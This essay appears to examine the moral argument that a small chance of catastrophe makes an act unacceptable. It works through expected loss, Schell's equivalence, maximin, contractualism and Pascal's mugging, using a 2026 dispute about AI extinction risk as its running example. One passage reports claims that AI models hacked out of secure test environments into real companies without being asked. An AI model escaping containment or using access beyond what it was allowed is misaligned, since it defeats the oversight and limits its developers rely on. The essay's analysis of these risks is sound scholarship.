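# Stories of Disaster and the Moral Weight of a Small Chance of Catastrophe

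## What the argument says and how stories enter it

According to the small-chance argument, an act is unacceptable because it carries a small probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe here is a loss so large or irreversible that ordinary benefits do not obviously make up for it. Philosophers worked out versions of the argument for nuclear weapons in the 1980s and later for climate change. Engineers and regulators encounter the same reasoning when they decide how safe a reactor, a ship or an airliner has to be. People who make the argument usually illustrate it with a fable, a novel, a film or an actual accident, or ask whether you would board a plane that might crash.

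A recent dispute about artificial intelligence contains most parts of the argument. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives", as Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes him as saying that he thought the risk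 from present models was low. He worried about a future system that arises once AI begins to improve AI.

The aircraft comparison entered the argument through the press. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the company's next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing had not worked out how to make it safe. The odds applied to future aircraft, not to the flight the passenger was about to take.

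Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sceptics suspected the post was marketing by two companies about to sell shares to the public, which Coxon denied. Lichtenberg cautions that a belief can spread simply because people keep running into it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's reach is therefore not in itself evidence that his warning is more credible than earlier ones from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, or Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

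### The four premises

Without its illustrations, the argument has four premises:

1. The act carries a chance of catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe is too bad for the act's ordinary benefits to offset.
3. Some alternative lowers the chance at a bearable cost.
4. Nobody may take a chance of that size when such an alternative exists.

The four premises together imply that the act is unacceptable, but no three of them do. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 10% chance of killing him has accepted a grave danger, but if he will certainly die without it, premise 3 fails and few people would call him reckless. The phrase "of that size" ties premise 4 to premise 1. A rule against one-in-ten chances of disaster is much easier to accept than a rule against one-in-a-billion chances, and accepting the first does not commit someone to the second.

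In the September dispute, Hubinger's figure serves as premise 1, which several critics challenged. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the extinction scenario but grants that AI carries many real risks. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2 when the catastrophe is everyone's death.

Premise 3 is harder to assess because it depends on who is acting. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities, and he conceded that this would be costly. A ban is an option for governments, but a single company faces a different choice. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, describe it as a dilemma: slow down and perhaps fall behind, or press on and perhaps lose control. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believe that no rival would act responsibly. If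 they are right, a company that stopped alone might not lower the chance of catastrophe at all. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called in July for tools to slow the work deliberately, a proposal that also depends on more than one company acting.

Premise 4 mostly went unstated. The Boeing picture implied it, as did Axios' remark that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

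The closest published match to the four premises comes from the philosophy of climate change. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Shue (2015) argues that people must take prompt and robust action whenever the possible losses are massive, their likelihood passes a threshold, and the costs of prevention are not excessive. They ought then, he says, to bring the probability as close to zero as they can, and stop only when further effort would cost an inordinate amount or compelling evidence shows that the probability is low after all.

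A danger passes Shue's threshold when scientists understand well how the loss would come about and can observe that the conditions for it are building up. For climate change, the mechanism is the warming effect of carbon dioxide, and the condition building up is the burning of fossil fuel. Shue calls this test the "anti-paranoia requirement" because it excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined. Since the threshold is not a number, premise 1 can stand without a precise probability. He points out that an unknown probability is not necessarily small.

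Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote on the ethics of technology in the 1970s, held a much stricter form of premise 4. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes his rule that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". Read literally, the rule forbids the gamble whatever the alternatives cost, which makes premise 3 unnecessary. Jonas and Shue therefore agree about many cases but disagree about the hard ones, and their reasons for any such rule need separate support.

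### Probability, expected loss, credence and frequency

The everyday word "risk" is too ambiguous for premises 1 and 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common senses, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. That product entered risk analysis with an influential study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Two people can agree on every fact about a reactor and still disagree about whether the risk is small, because one means the probability and the other means the product.

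A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. The probability of rolling a four with a fair die is 1/6, or about 0.17. The probability of at least one four in two rolls is 1 − (5/6)² = 11/36, or about 0.31. Even when an event is unlikely on a single trial, the chance that it happens at least once grows with the number of trials.

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A ferry crossing with one chance in 1,000 of drowning 200 people has an expected loss of 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 deaths. So does a repair job with one chance in five of killing a single worker. The figure is an average over many crossings or repairs. It doesn't settle whether the two gambles are equally bad, which is a moral question. When the loss is vast, even a tiny probability gives a large expected loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the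 mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this reasoning to value a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction at more than eight million expected lives.

Probabilities differ in both source and meaning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) mentions five distinct though related concepts of probability, and arguments about catastrophe rely mostly on two of them.

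A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. If Ana is equally willing to bet on rain tomorrow and on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red, her credence in rain is 0.3. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is a credence, and so are the answers to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. Researchers call such a number a p(doom), though people differ on what counts as doom.

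A frequency is how often an event happens in a counted number of trials or hours. If a type of pump fails 4 times in 200,000 hours of running, its failure frequency is one per 50,000 hours. This figure summarizes recorded failures and running hours, so anyone with the log can check it.

Credence and frequency often match. An engineer whose only information is the pump's log will probably adopt the failure frequency it records as her credence that the pump fails in the next hour. A new type of pump has no log, so she has to rely on judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between failure rates based on long, well-documented use of a component and experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need continual revision.

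Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that Hubinger's figure rests entirely on judgment. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepts that credences help people compare their beliefs and update them as information arrives. But he objects to announcing them in public, because listeners who hear "10%" from a senior scientist will assume that it is based on data. He is happy for the same people to explain how things could go wrong, as long as they leave out the number.

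### Unreasonable loss

A loss is unreasonable if it came from a risk nobody should have taken, given what people could have known beforehand. This does not depend on the size of the loss. An unforeseeable earthquake may kill thousands in a city that followed the best building standards of its day, and that loss need not be unreasonable. If a pilot takes off after a mechanic has warned him about an engine, and his only passenger dies when it fails, the loss is much smaller but it is unreasonable. The decision to fly would have been just as bad if the engine had held out, although there would have been no loss.

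The test depends on what people *could* have known, not only on what they did know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a substantial report in 1990, and Shue holds that any ignorance of the subject among political leaders after about that date is culpable, if not wilful. Yet the collapse of the West Antarctic ice may have begun earlier. Research he cites suggests that thinning could have loosened part of the ice from the sea floor several decades before 1996, perhaps around the Second World War, whereas the glaciologist J. H. Mercer's warning about that ice sheet dates from 1978. If a leader of the 1940s helped to set off the thinning, the resulting loss could be immense, and it could still be hard to call his conduct unreasonable.

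The small-chance argument predicts a loss that is both large and unreasonable. Premise 2 implies that the loss would be large, and premises 3 and 4 imply that it would be unreasonable, because someone took a forbidden risk when a bearable alternative was available.

### Three jobs for a story

Stories enter the argument at different points, and a story that is well suited to one point may be useless at another.

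One job of stories is to make an outcome imaginable, which supports premise 2. Few people can feel anything about "eight billion deaths." Gowers makes the stakes personal by asking whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without working to reduce it. Jonas called this method the heuristics of fear. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains his reasoning that people know what they do not want much sooner than they know what they want, so moral philosophy should consult fears before wishes to learn what people cherish. Jonas considered this a useful starting point for ethics, not the final word. He also wanted gloomy forecasts to take priority over hopeful ones, but that is a rule about how to act, so it belongs with premise 4. Picturing a flooded city teaches someone what a flood would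 destroy, but not what to give up to avoid one.

A story can also test a moral principle, and so support premise 4. In a very short example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some doubt about whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect, and the airline can err either by flying with a bad engine or by delaying the flight for a good one. Nearly everyone prefers the needless delay. Since the danger and the remedy are stipulated, readers have no facts to dispute and are judging the principle. If the teller adds a donated heart on board, and a patient who will die unless it arrives within four hours, some readers will change their minds, which shows that their original verdict depended on the delay doing little harm. The test works even though the engine, the heart and the patient never existed. Axios' Boeing official works in the same way, since the odds are fixed and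 the reader has only to judge them. That example leaves premise 3 open, though, because the danger belongs to the next generation of aircraft and a passenger who gets off the plane escapes nothing.

Finally, a story can serve as evidence of how likely the outcome is, which supports premise 1. In September, Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, pointed out that models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. He offered these real events as a reason to think that loss of control could happen on a larger scale. Engineers use accident histories in a similar way. Before air bags became common around 1990, safety engineers had tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies representing people of many weights, including infants and pregnant women. Engineers then studied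 real crashes, found injuries that the tests had not prevented, and made such injuries rarer and milder.

Stories used in these ways give little support to premise 3, because whether a safer course exists without too much sacrifice depends on engineering, money and what rivals will do.

A story can affect listeners in several ways at once, and they may not notice which one has moved them. Ball suspects something like this in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry has been able to spread because audiences already know many tales about intelligent machines. He thinks people who gasp at "10%" are responding to something those tales made easy to picture, and that they mistake this ease for a sign that it is likely. Marks's account of escaped models offers a kind of reply, since it comes from the companies' own test records rather than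 fiction. But neither man's story answers the evidential question of how far a handful of incidents can raise the probability of extinction.

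## Why a small chance of catastrophe might be unacceptable

Premise 4 of the small-chance argument is that nobody may take a given chance of catastrophe when a safer course would require only a bearable sacrifice. This is a moral claim, so accident records can't establish it. Philosophers have offered four grounds for it: the expected loss is too large; a possible extinction deserves the same response as a certain one; people who cannot trust the probabilities should guard against the worst case; and the act wrongs the people it endangers. Someone can accept one of these grounds and reject the others. These grounds also differ on whether it matters that a chance is 1% rather than 10%.

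### Expected loss

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration of the first ground in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal. He was replying to the claim in two essays that a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances and so has no reason to vote. Parfit granted that when only one life is at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death may not be worth considering. But most people would not call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about the same chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 0.000001 deaths in the first case and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 death in the second.

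The same multiplication applies to benefits. Parfit used an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought American state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would bring 200 million Americans an average net benefit of B each, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × B ÷ 100 million, or 2B. An altruist therefore has reason to vote whenever B is more than half the burden of voting.

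Parfit (1984) added in *Reasons and Persons* that people often run a small risk many times over. Suppose each critical component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance a day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Ten reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk 10,000 times a day, or a million times in 100 days. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those 100 days is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Engineers who ignored every chance of one in a million or less would therefore ignore a probable disaster.

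The engineer's case is easy because a risk taken a million times is no longer small, but a single gamble is harder to judge. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, equates a 0.002% chance of a million deaths with 20 deaths, because that is the average number per gamble if the gamble is repeated many times. He argues that a project not worth 20 deaths is not worth that chance either. This appeal to averages looks weak for extinction, because after one bad result nobody would be left to take the gamble again.

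Expected-loss reasoning does not have to rely on the long run, however. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) defends it using the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. One common axiom is that a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a 1% chance of A to a 1% chance of B, if everything else is equal. This is plausible even for a choice nobody will face again. Broome admits there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory, but thinks it is closer to the truth than its rivals.

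Broome concludes that the most likely outcome may not be the one that should settle a decision. A house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that the owner should buy an extinguisher. He complains that climate reports concentrated on likely warming when the unlikely extremes may matter more. More than half of the published probability distributions he discusses gave at least a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6.7°C. That much warming could cause the human population to collapse, and quite possibly to die out.

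Broome then tests whether this small chance of catastrophe outweighs the harm climate change is likely to do. The likely harm already includes tens of millions of deaths. If the catastrophe would kill billions and has a 1% chance of happening, its expected deaths also come to tens of millions. Its expected loss is far larger only if the sum includes people who would never be born. On what he calls a very conservative estimate, extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives, and 1% of ten trillion is 100 billion.

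Whether those missing lives count as a loss is a hard question. Broome thinks most people value improving the lives of those who exist but see nothing good in adding more people. He calls this the intuition of neutrality. Anyone who holds it has to explain why extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it involves. Broome leaves the question open, but insists that nobody can say whether the small chance should govern climate policy without judging how bad the catastrophe would be.

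A defender of the small-chance argument can avoid this dispute by counting only people now alive. Gowers did this when he valued a 0.1% cut in extinction risk at eight million expected lives, a thousandth of the current population. That figure is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, whereas cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth would save about 800,000 expected lives. Gowers offered the number in support of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. The 0.1% cut is a supposition about what they might achieve, not an estimate.

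Calculations that include distant generations are more sensitive to their assumptions. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people making these calculations often treat a measure as if it lowered risk over the whole future rather than for a limited period, ignore other dangers that could end humanity anyway, and neglect how populations change. He thinks correcting these mistakes may reduce the value of lowering existential risk enough to threaten the case for prioritizing it.

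A more basic objection is that expected loss alone never rules out an act. An act with an enormous expected loss is still acceptable if its expected benefit is larger, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used expected benefits to argue for accepting a high risk from AI. But premise 4 applies only where a safer course requires a bearable sacrifice, and people can use expected loss to judge which sacrifices are bearable. If the safer course requires a sacrifice smaller than the expected loss it prevents, people should take it. This supports a conditional rule against gambling with catastrophe, but an unconditional rule would need a different justification.

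### Possibility treated as certainty

In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book that began as a series of *New Yorker* articles on nuclear war, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that extinction differs in kind from every other risk because it would end all human purposes at once. He reasoned that the risk may be a fraction, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity." He granted that there is a great scientific difference between the possibility and the certainty that a nuclear war would bring extinction, but wrote that "morally they are the same."

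If the stake is infinite, a 10% chance of losing it and a 1% chance both have an infinite expected loss, so cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would achieve nothing. If the stake is eight billion lives, the same cut lowers the expected loss from 800 million deaths to 80 million. A principle under which that reduction has no value would be useless to anyone trying to make nuclear war less likely.

It would also undercut Schell's own proposal of complete disarmament. He argued that if nations kept their conventional forces and went to war, nuclear weapons would soon reappear. Even complete disarmament presumably leaves some chance that a nation will rearm, and any chance, multiplied by infinity, gives the same infinite loss as the arms race.

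On a more charitable reading, Schell is discussing uncertainty about whether a nuclear war *would cause* extinction, not about whether the war will happen. He wants people to act as if a nuclear war would certainly cause extinction, but they can still care about how likely war is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war, and a 20% chance that such a war would kill everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Schell would have people act as though it were 10%, but making war less likely would still lower that figure.

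On this reading, Schell exaggerates the danger without making all dangers equal. But smaller arsenals, or food stores that let some people survive a ruined harvest, could make a nuclear war less likely to end the species, and someone who follows his instruction to assume that any such war would do so has no reason to value them for that. A later review in The New York Review of Books contrasts Schell's instruction with the need to accept uncertainty and learn to act in the midst of it.

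The claim that "we have no right to gamble" doesn't depend on an infinite stake either. A follower of Schell could give strict priority to making extinction as unlikely as possible, and consider other goods only when two options carry the same risk of extinction. Under this rule, a 1% risk is better than a 10% risk. But the rule would also require the world to give up hospitals, schools and most of its income if that made extinction a billionth less likely. Premise 3, that the cost is bearable, would no longer matter, and few people would accept the rule once they saw how much they might have to give up.

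*The fate of the Earth* explains why Schell ranked extinction above every other loss by contrasting two imaginary catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may in time repopulate the world. In the other, a substance sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so no one's life is shortened but the species dies out. The second case isolates the loss of future generations, which Schell thought was in a sense even greater than the deaths of everyone now alive.

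In *The End of the Future*, a 1982 review in the London Review of Books, Jeff McMahan found this only partly justified. Suppose extinction is terrible because it denies life to a vast number of people who would have been glad to live. Suppose also that humanity could settle a second planet, which would roughly double the number of future people. Staying on Earth would then deny life to about as many people as extinction would, so by Schell's reasoning it should be just as bad. McMahan doubted that Schell would accept that. Schell seemed to care that humanity should continue through time, and counting worthwhile lives does not explain why that matters.

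The remaining argument is that extinction, unlike other disasters, leaves no second chance. That is a good reason to give it great weight, but not to treat its possibility as a certainty. Broome also rejects the claim that the stakes are infinite, arguing that humans are a finite species on a finite planet, so there is a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be.

### Precaution and the worst case

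For many feared catastrophes, nobody has a probability estimate reliable enough to use in an expected-value calculation. A precautionary principle calls for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* connects such principles with the maxim "Live to fight another day." People can usually try again after missing a benefit, but they may not be able to after a ruinous loss.

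The most exact rule of this kind is maximin, which requires choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi used an example to show how odd the results can be. A man with a dull job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. Because he could die in a crash, which is worse than keeping a dull job, maximin requires him to stay, however unlikely a crash is.

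John Rawls, the political philosopher who used maximin to argue for his principles of justice, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, who works on the ethics of climate change, adapted those circumstances into a "core" precautionary principle. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call his paper seminal and observe that philosophers increasingly favour a principle of this type for possible catastrophes. Gardiner would use maximin only when four conditions hold:

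- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The principle doesn't apply to Harsanyi's traveller, because airlines have long accident records and he cares a good deal about the better job. A company deciding whether to release an untested microbe for a slight rise in crop yields might meet all four conditions. The fourth condition serves the same purpose as Shue's anti-paranoia requirement. Hopster presents both as different ways of excluding dreamed-up disasters, alongside a de minimis requirement, which sets aside catastrophes that are too improbable.

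Under the first condition, Gardiner's principle would not apply if experts had a 1% figure they could trust. It suits a rough credence such as Hubinger's much better than a well-measured frequency. Maximin also has the same fault as Schell's infinite stake, in that it gives no reason to cut a risk from 10% to 1%, because the worst outcome remains just as bad. Gardiner can reply, as Schell cannot, that people who don't know the probabilities can't be confident they have made such a cut.

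*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as though unknown probabilities were unfavourable, from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 1% chance of losing 500 has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so a person who maximizes expected value accepts it.

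A risk-avoidant person can value the gamble by starting from the worst outcome, −500, and adding the possible improvement of 510 at a reduced weight. If she squares the 99% chance of that improvement, the gamble is worth −500 + 0.9801 × 510, or about −0.15, so she declines. She still takes the probabilities into account, since she would accept the same gamble if the chance of the loss fell to 0.1%. That makes risk avoidance a better basis than maximin for rejecting a known small chance of catastrophe.

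Risk aversion does not always favour preventing extinction. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) examines an argument that people who decide on behalf of future generations should be risk-avoidant by default. On this argument, preventing extinction becomes less desirable, because humanity's survival carries serious risks of its own. Some possible futures may be worse than extinction, and a risk-avoidant person gives those futures extra weight.

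The best-known objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. Neil Manson raised a version of this objection against what he called the catastrophe principle, which is roughly that if an activity might lead to catastrophe, people should take measures to prevent it, however improbable the catastrophe is. But any such measures might also lead to catastrophe. A sudden ban on greenhouse gases, for example, could conceivably wreck the world economy and set off a world war. People following the principle would then have to both impose the ban and not impose it. Manson compared this with an old reply to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The reply is that there might be a God who punishes people for believing for that reason.

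The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the objection using more realistic dangers. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A rule against creating serious risks rules out both the plants and the coal, so Sunstein called the principle paralysing. He argued that people avoid this paralysis only by noticing some risks and overlooking the rest.

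Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes answers Manson well because it excludes far-fetched chains of events, such as a greenhouse-gas ban leading to a world war, but it does little to answer Sunstein, because nuclear accidents and coal smoke are both realistic. When both options threaten a catastrophe, choosing between them requires comparing how bad and how likely each catastrophe is, which means returning to expected loss or something close to it. Precaution gives clear guidance when one option risks catastrophe and the only downside of the other is lost money or time.

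*There is no core to precaution* gives a more sweeping reply to Gardiner, based on how people avoid danger in navigation. It argues that several distinct navigational practices match ordinary judgements about precaution better than his principle does, and that no single rule or formula captures them all. If so, a failure of maximin would not discredit every form of caution. But anyone who invokes "the precautionary principle" against a technology would still have to say which practice they mean and why it fits.

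### Wronging the people at risk

Coxon accused the AI companies of gambling with *our* lives. On this fourth ground, a chance of catastrophe is unacceptable because the risk-taker wrongs the people he exposes to it. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of dying on a mountain may be foolish, but he wrongs nobody. If he secretly exposes a stranger to the same chance for his own profit, the expected loss is still 0.01 deaths, but he does wrong even if the stranger comes to no harm.

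Consent can make a risk legitimate, but it can't be required for every risk, since no driver could get permission from every pedestrian she passes. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the observation that some risks are permissible only if the person exposed agrees, while others are permissible without agreement. In at least some cases, a person who imposes a risk also owes compensation if the harm occurs.

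Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed a test for when people may be exposed to risk without their individual consent. He argued that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Other considerations can override this right, but only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and nearly all of them benefit from roads. A factory that poisons a village to enrich distant shareholders fails it, even if the shareholders gain more than the villagers lose.

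Contractualists reach similar conclusions from a more general theory. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so many people's minor objections do not simply add up to outweigh one person's grave objection. Risk creates a problem for this theory because it is unclear whether to judge a person's objection before or after anyone knows who will suffer.

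The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism illustrates the difference with the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If we judge a rule that permits driving afterwards (*ex post*), Bob can object that it led to his death, and no other person's convenience matters as much. Zameska explains that this form of contractualism counts the full outcome regardless of how probable it was. If we judge the rule beforehand (*ex ante*), Bob has only a very small chance of death to set against many benefits he is almost sure to receive, so he cannot reasonably object.

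The *ex post* approach threatens to prohibit almost every useful activity, because in a large population someone will die from it. *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (Ashford, 2003) uses the example of people on the ground killed by falling aircraft. Each victim loses their life, while each traveller would lose only time or convenience without air travel, so air travel has to stop if losses are compared one person at a time. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) raises the same difficulty with a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. The vaccine is in every child's interest beforehand, but the expected number of deaths is 100, and at least one child will almost certainly die.

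Cases like these have led most contractualists, now including Scanlon, to judge objections beforehand (*ex ante*) or to combine the two approaches. But a version of the aircraft case is also a problem for the *ex ante* approach. Jeb is an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. He gains nothing from air travel and runs a small risk of being hit by debris, so he seems to have a reasonable objection even before anything falls. The reply favored in the encyclopedia is to judge a broader principle than one about flying. Jeb benefits from a society where people may pursue their own way of life even if it puts others at slight risk, and his own way of life depends on that freedom.

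This reply works for slight risks, but a project with a substantial chance of killing everyone is hardly an ordinary part of living together. Jeb could reject a principle that allowed such a project and still keep his own freedom.

Judging objections beforehand has a stranger result when more people are at risk. Parfit's engineer imposes a one-in-a-million chance of death on each of a million people. Each has exactly the same objection as the lone person in Parfit's other case, whose danger Parfit thought it might be irrational to consider. If objections cannot be added together, the million people have no stronger case than the one, and the number of people at risk, which made the engineer's risk alarming, no longer matters.

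Francis sharpens this problem with a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save those 800 or save Ted, a Californian who otherwise faces certain death. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on a strict *ex ante* view Ted has by far the strongest claim, and the rescuer should save him and let the 800 die. Francis considers this plainly wrong. Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* approach in *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) but accepts that it covers only part of morality. He suggests that people also have reasons to promote others' wellbeing, and that these can make it right to save the 800. Francis replies that if reasons of wellbeing give the right answer in such cases, it is unclear what individual complaints add.

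In the lottery 800 people are sure to die, whereas in a small-chance catastrophe probably nobody will. Francis therefore considers a second case, in which there is one chance in 10,000 that all eight million New Yorkers will die, while 100 Texans face certain death. Saving the New Yorkers prevents 800 expected deaths. But the usual *ex ante* view favours the Texans because each New Yorker's risk is tiny, and many *ex post* views favour them because probably no New Yorker will die. Francis disagrees with both, arguing that even a small risk of death gives someone a claim to be saved from death, which should count against certain deaths, and that many such claims can add up.

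If he is right, the fourth ground can explain why a small chance of mass death matters, but only by counting how many people are at risk. If he is wrong, it is weakest in the case where the small-chance argument needs it most, when each member of a very large group faces a very small risk. Future people are even harder to include. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk for their sake fare badly on both approaches if one doubts that small claims can simply be added together.

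The case against imposing a risk is much stronger when each person's own risk is substantial. If a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, then everyone alive bears a 1% chance of death, which is a serious objection even without adding together the risks to different people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies dangerous but useful activities. An airline can pay the family of someone hit by debris, but compensation would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

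### One risk on four grounds

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, most of whom never agreed to it, and a safer version would lower the chance to 0.1%. The arguments that such a risk is unacceptable differ most on how much the safer version is worth.

| Ground | The project at 1% | The safer version at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Equivalent to 80 million deaths; unacceptable unless the benefits are larger | Prevents 72 million expected deaths |
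| Schell's equivalence, with an infinite stake | As bad as certain extinction, whatever the benefits | No better |
| Maximin | Unacceptable if any alternative has a better worst case | No better, since the worst case is the same |
| Gardiner's conditions for maximin | Unacceptable if the 1% is a guess, little is at stake in benefits and a tolerable alternative exists; no verdict if the figure is reliable | No better while the conditions hold |
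| Wronging people, judged beforehand | Each person can object to a 1% chance of death unless she consents or gains enough in return | Each objection is about a tenth as strong |
| Wronging people, judged afterwards at full weight | Unacceptable, since each victim would lose her life; so is driving | No better, since the possible loss is the same |

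## When a chance is too small to count

Most people think Parfit's nuclear engineer was right to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Few would worry about a chance of one in 10^20, whatever the disaster. Yet a small-chance argument that rests only on expected loss has no lower limit, because a large enough catastrophe can keep the expected loss high however small the probability.

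### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a stake is harder to trust when the numbers are extreme. Lewis, in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, gives the example of a 10^-20 chance of 10^40 units of value. Its expected value is 10^-20 × 10^40 = 10^20 units, the same as 10^20 units for certain. If a unit is one life saved, anyone who chooses by expected value should take this gamble, which will almost certainly save nobody, over a sure way of saving all eight billion people alive, because the gamble's expected value is more than ten billion times higher.

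The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay such a person five dollars.

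The same argument can be made with a threat instead of a promise. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the Edinburgh philosopher Martin Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and claims to have the authority to order a nuclear strike if Smith refuses. Smith puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a billion, and the deaths from the war at several billion. Keeping the wallet would therefore cause several deaths in expectation, which is surely worse than losing a wallet.

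One way to resist the mugger is to become more sceptical as the stakes rise. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If the probability he assigned always fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, no promise could tempt him. The mugger wins by getting him to assign a single probability to the mugger keeping any promise, whatever its size, and only then choosing the reward.

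Doubting what strangers say doesn't help when nobody is making a claim. In Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, a shopper chooses between two grocery stores. The road to one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy whose absence from urgent talks then leads to nuclear war. That difference in risk could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. Smith takes the case from Dylan Balfour, whose *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* builds a version of Pascal's mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday acts will affect it.

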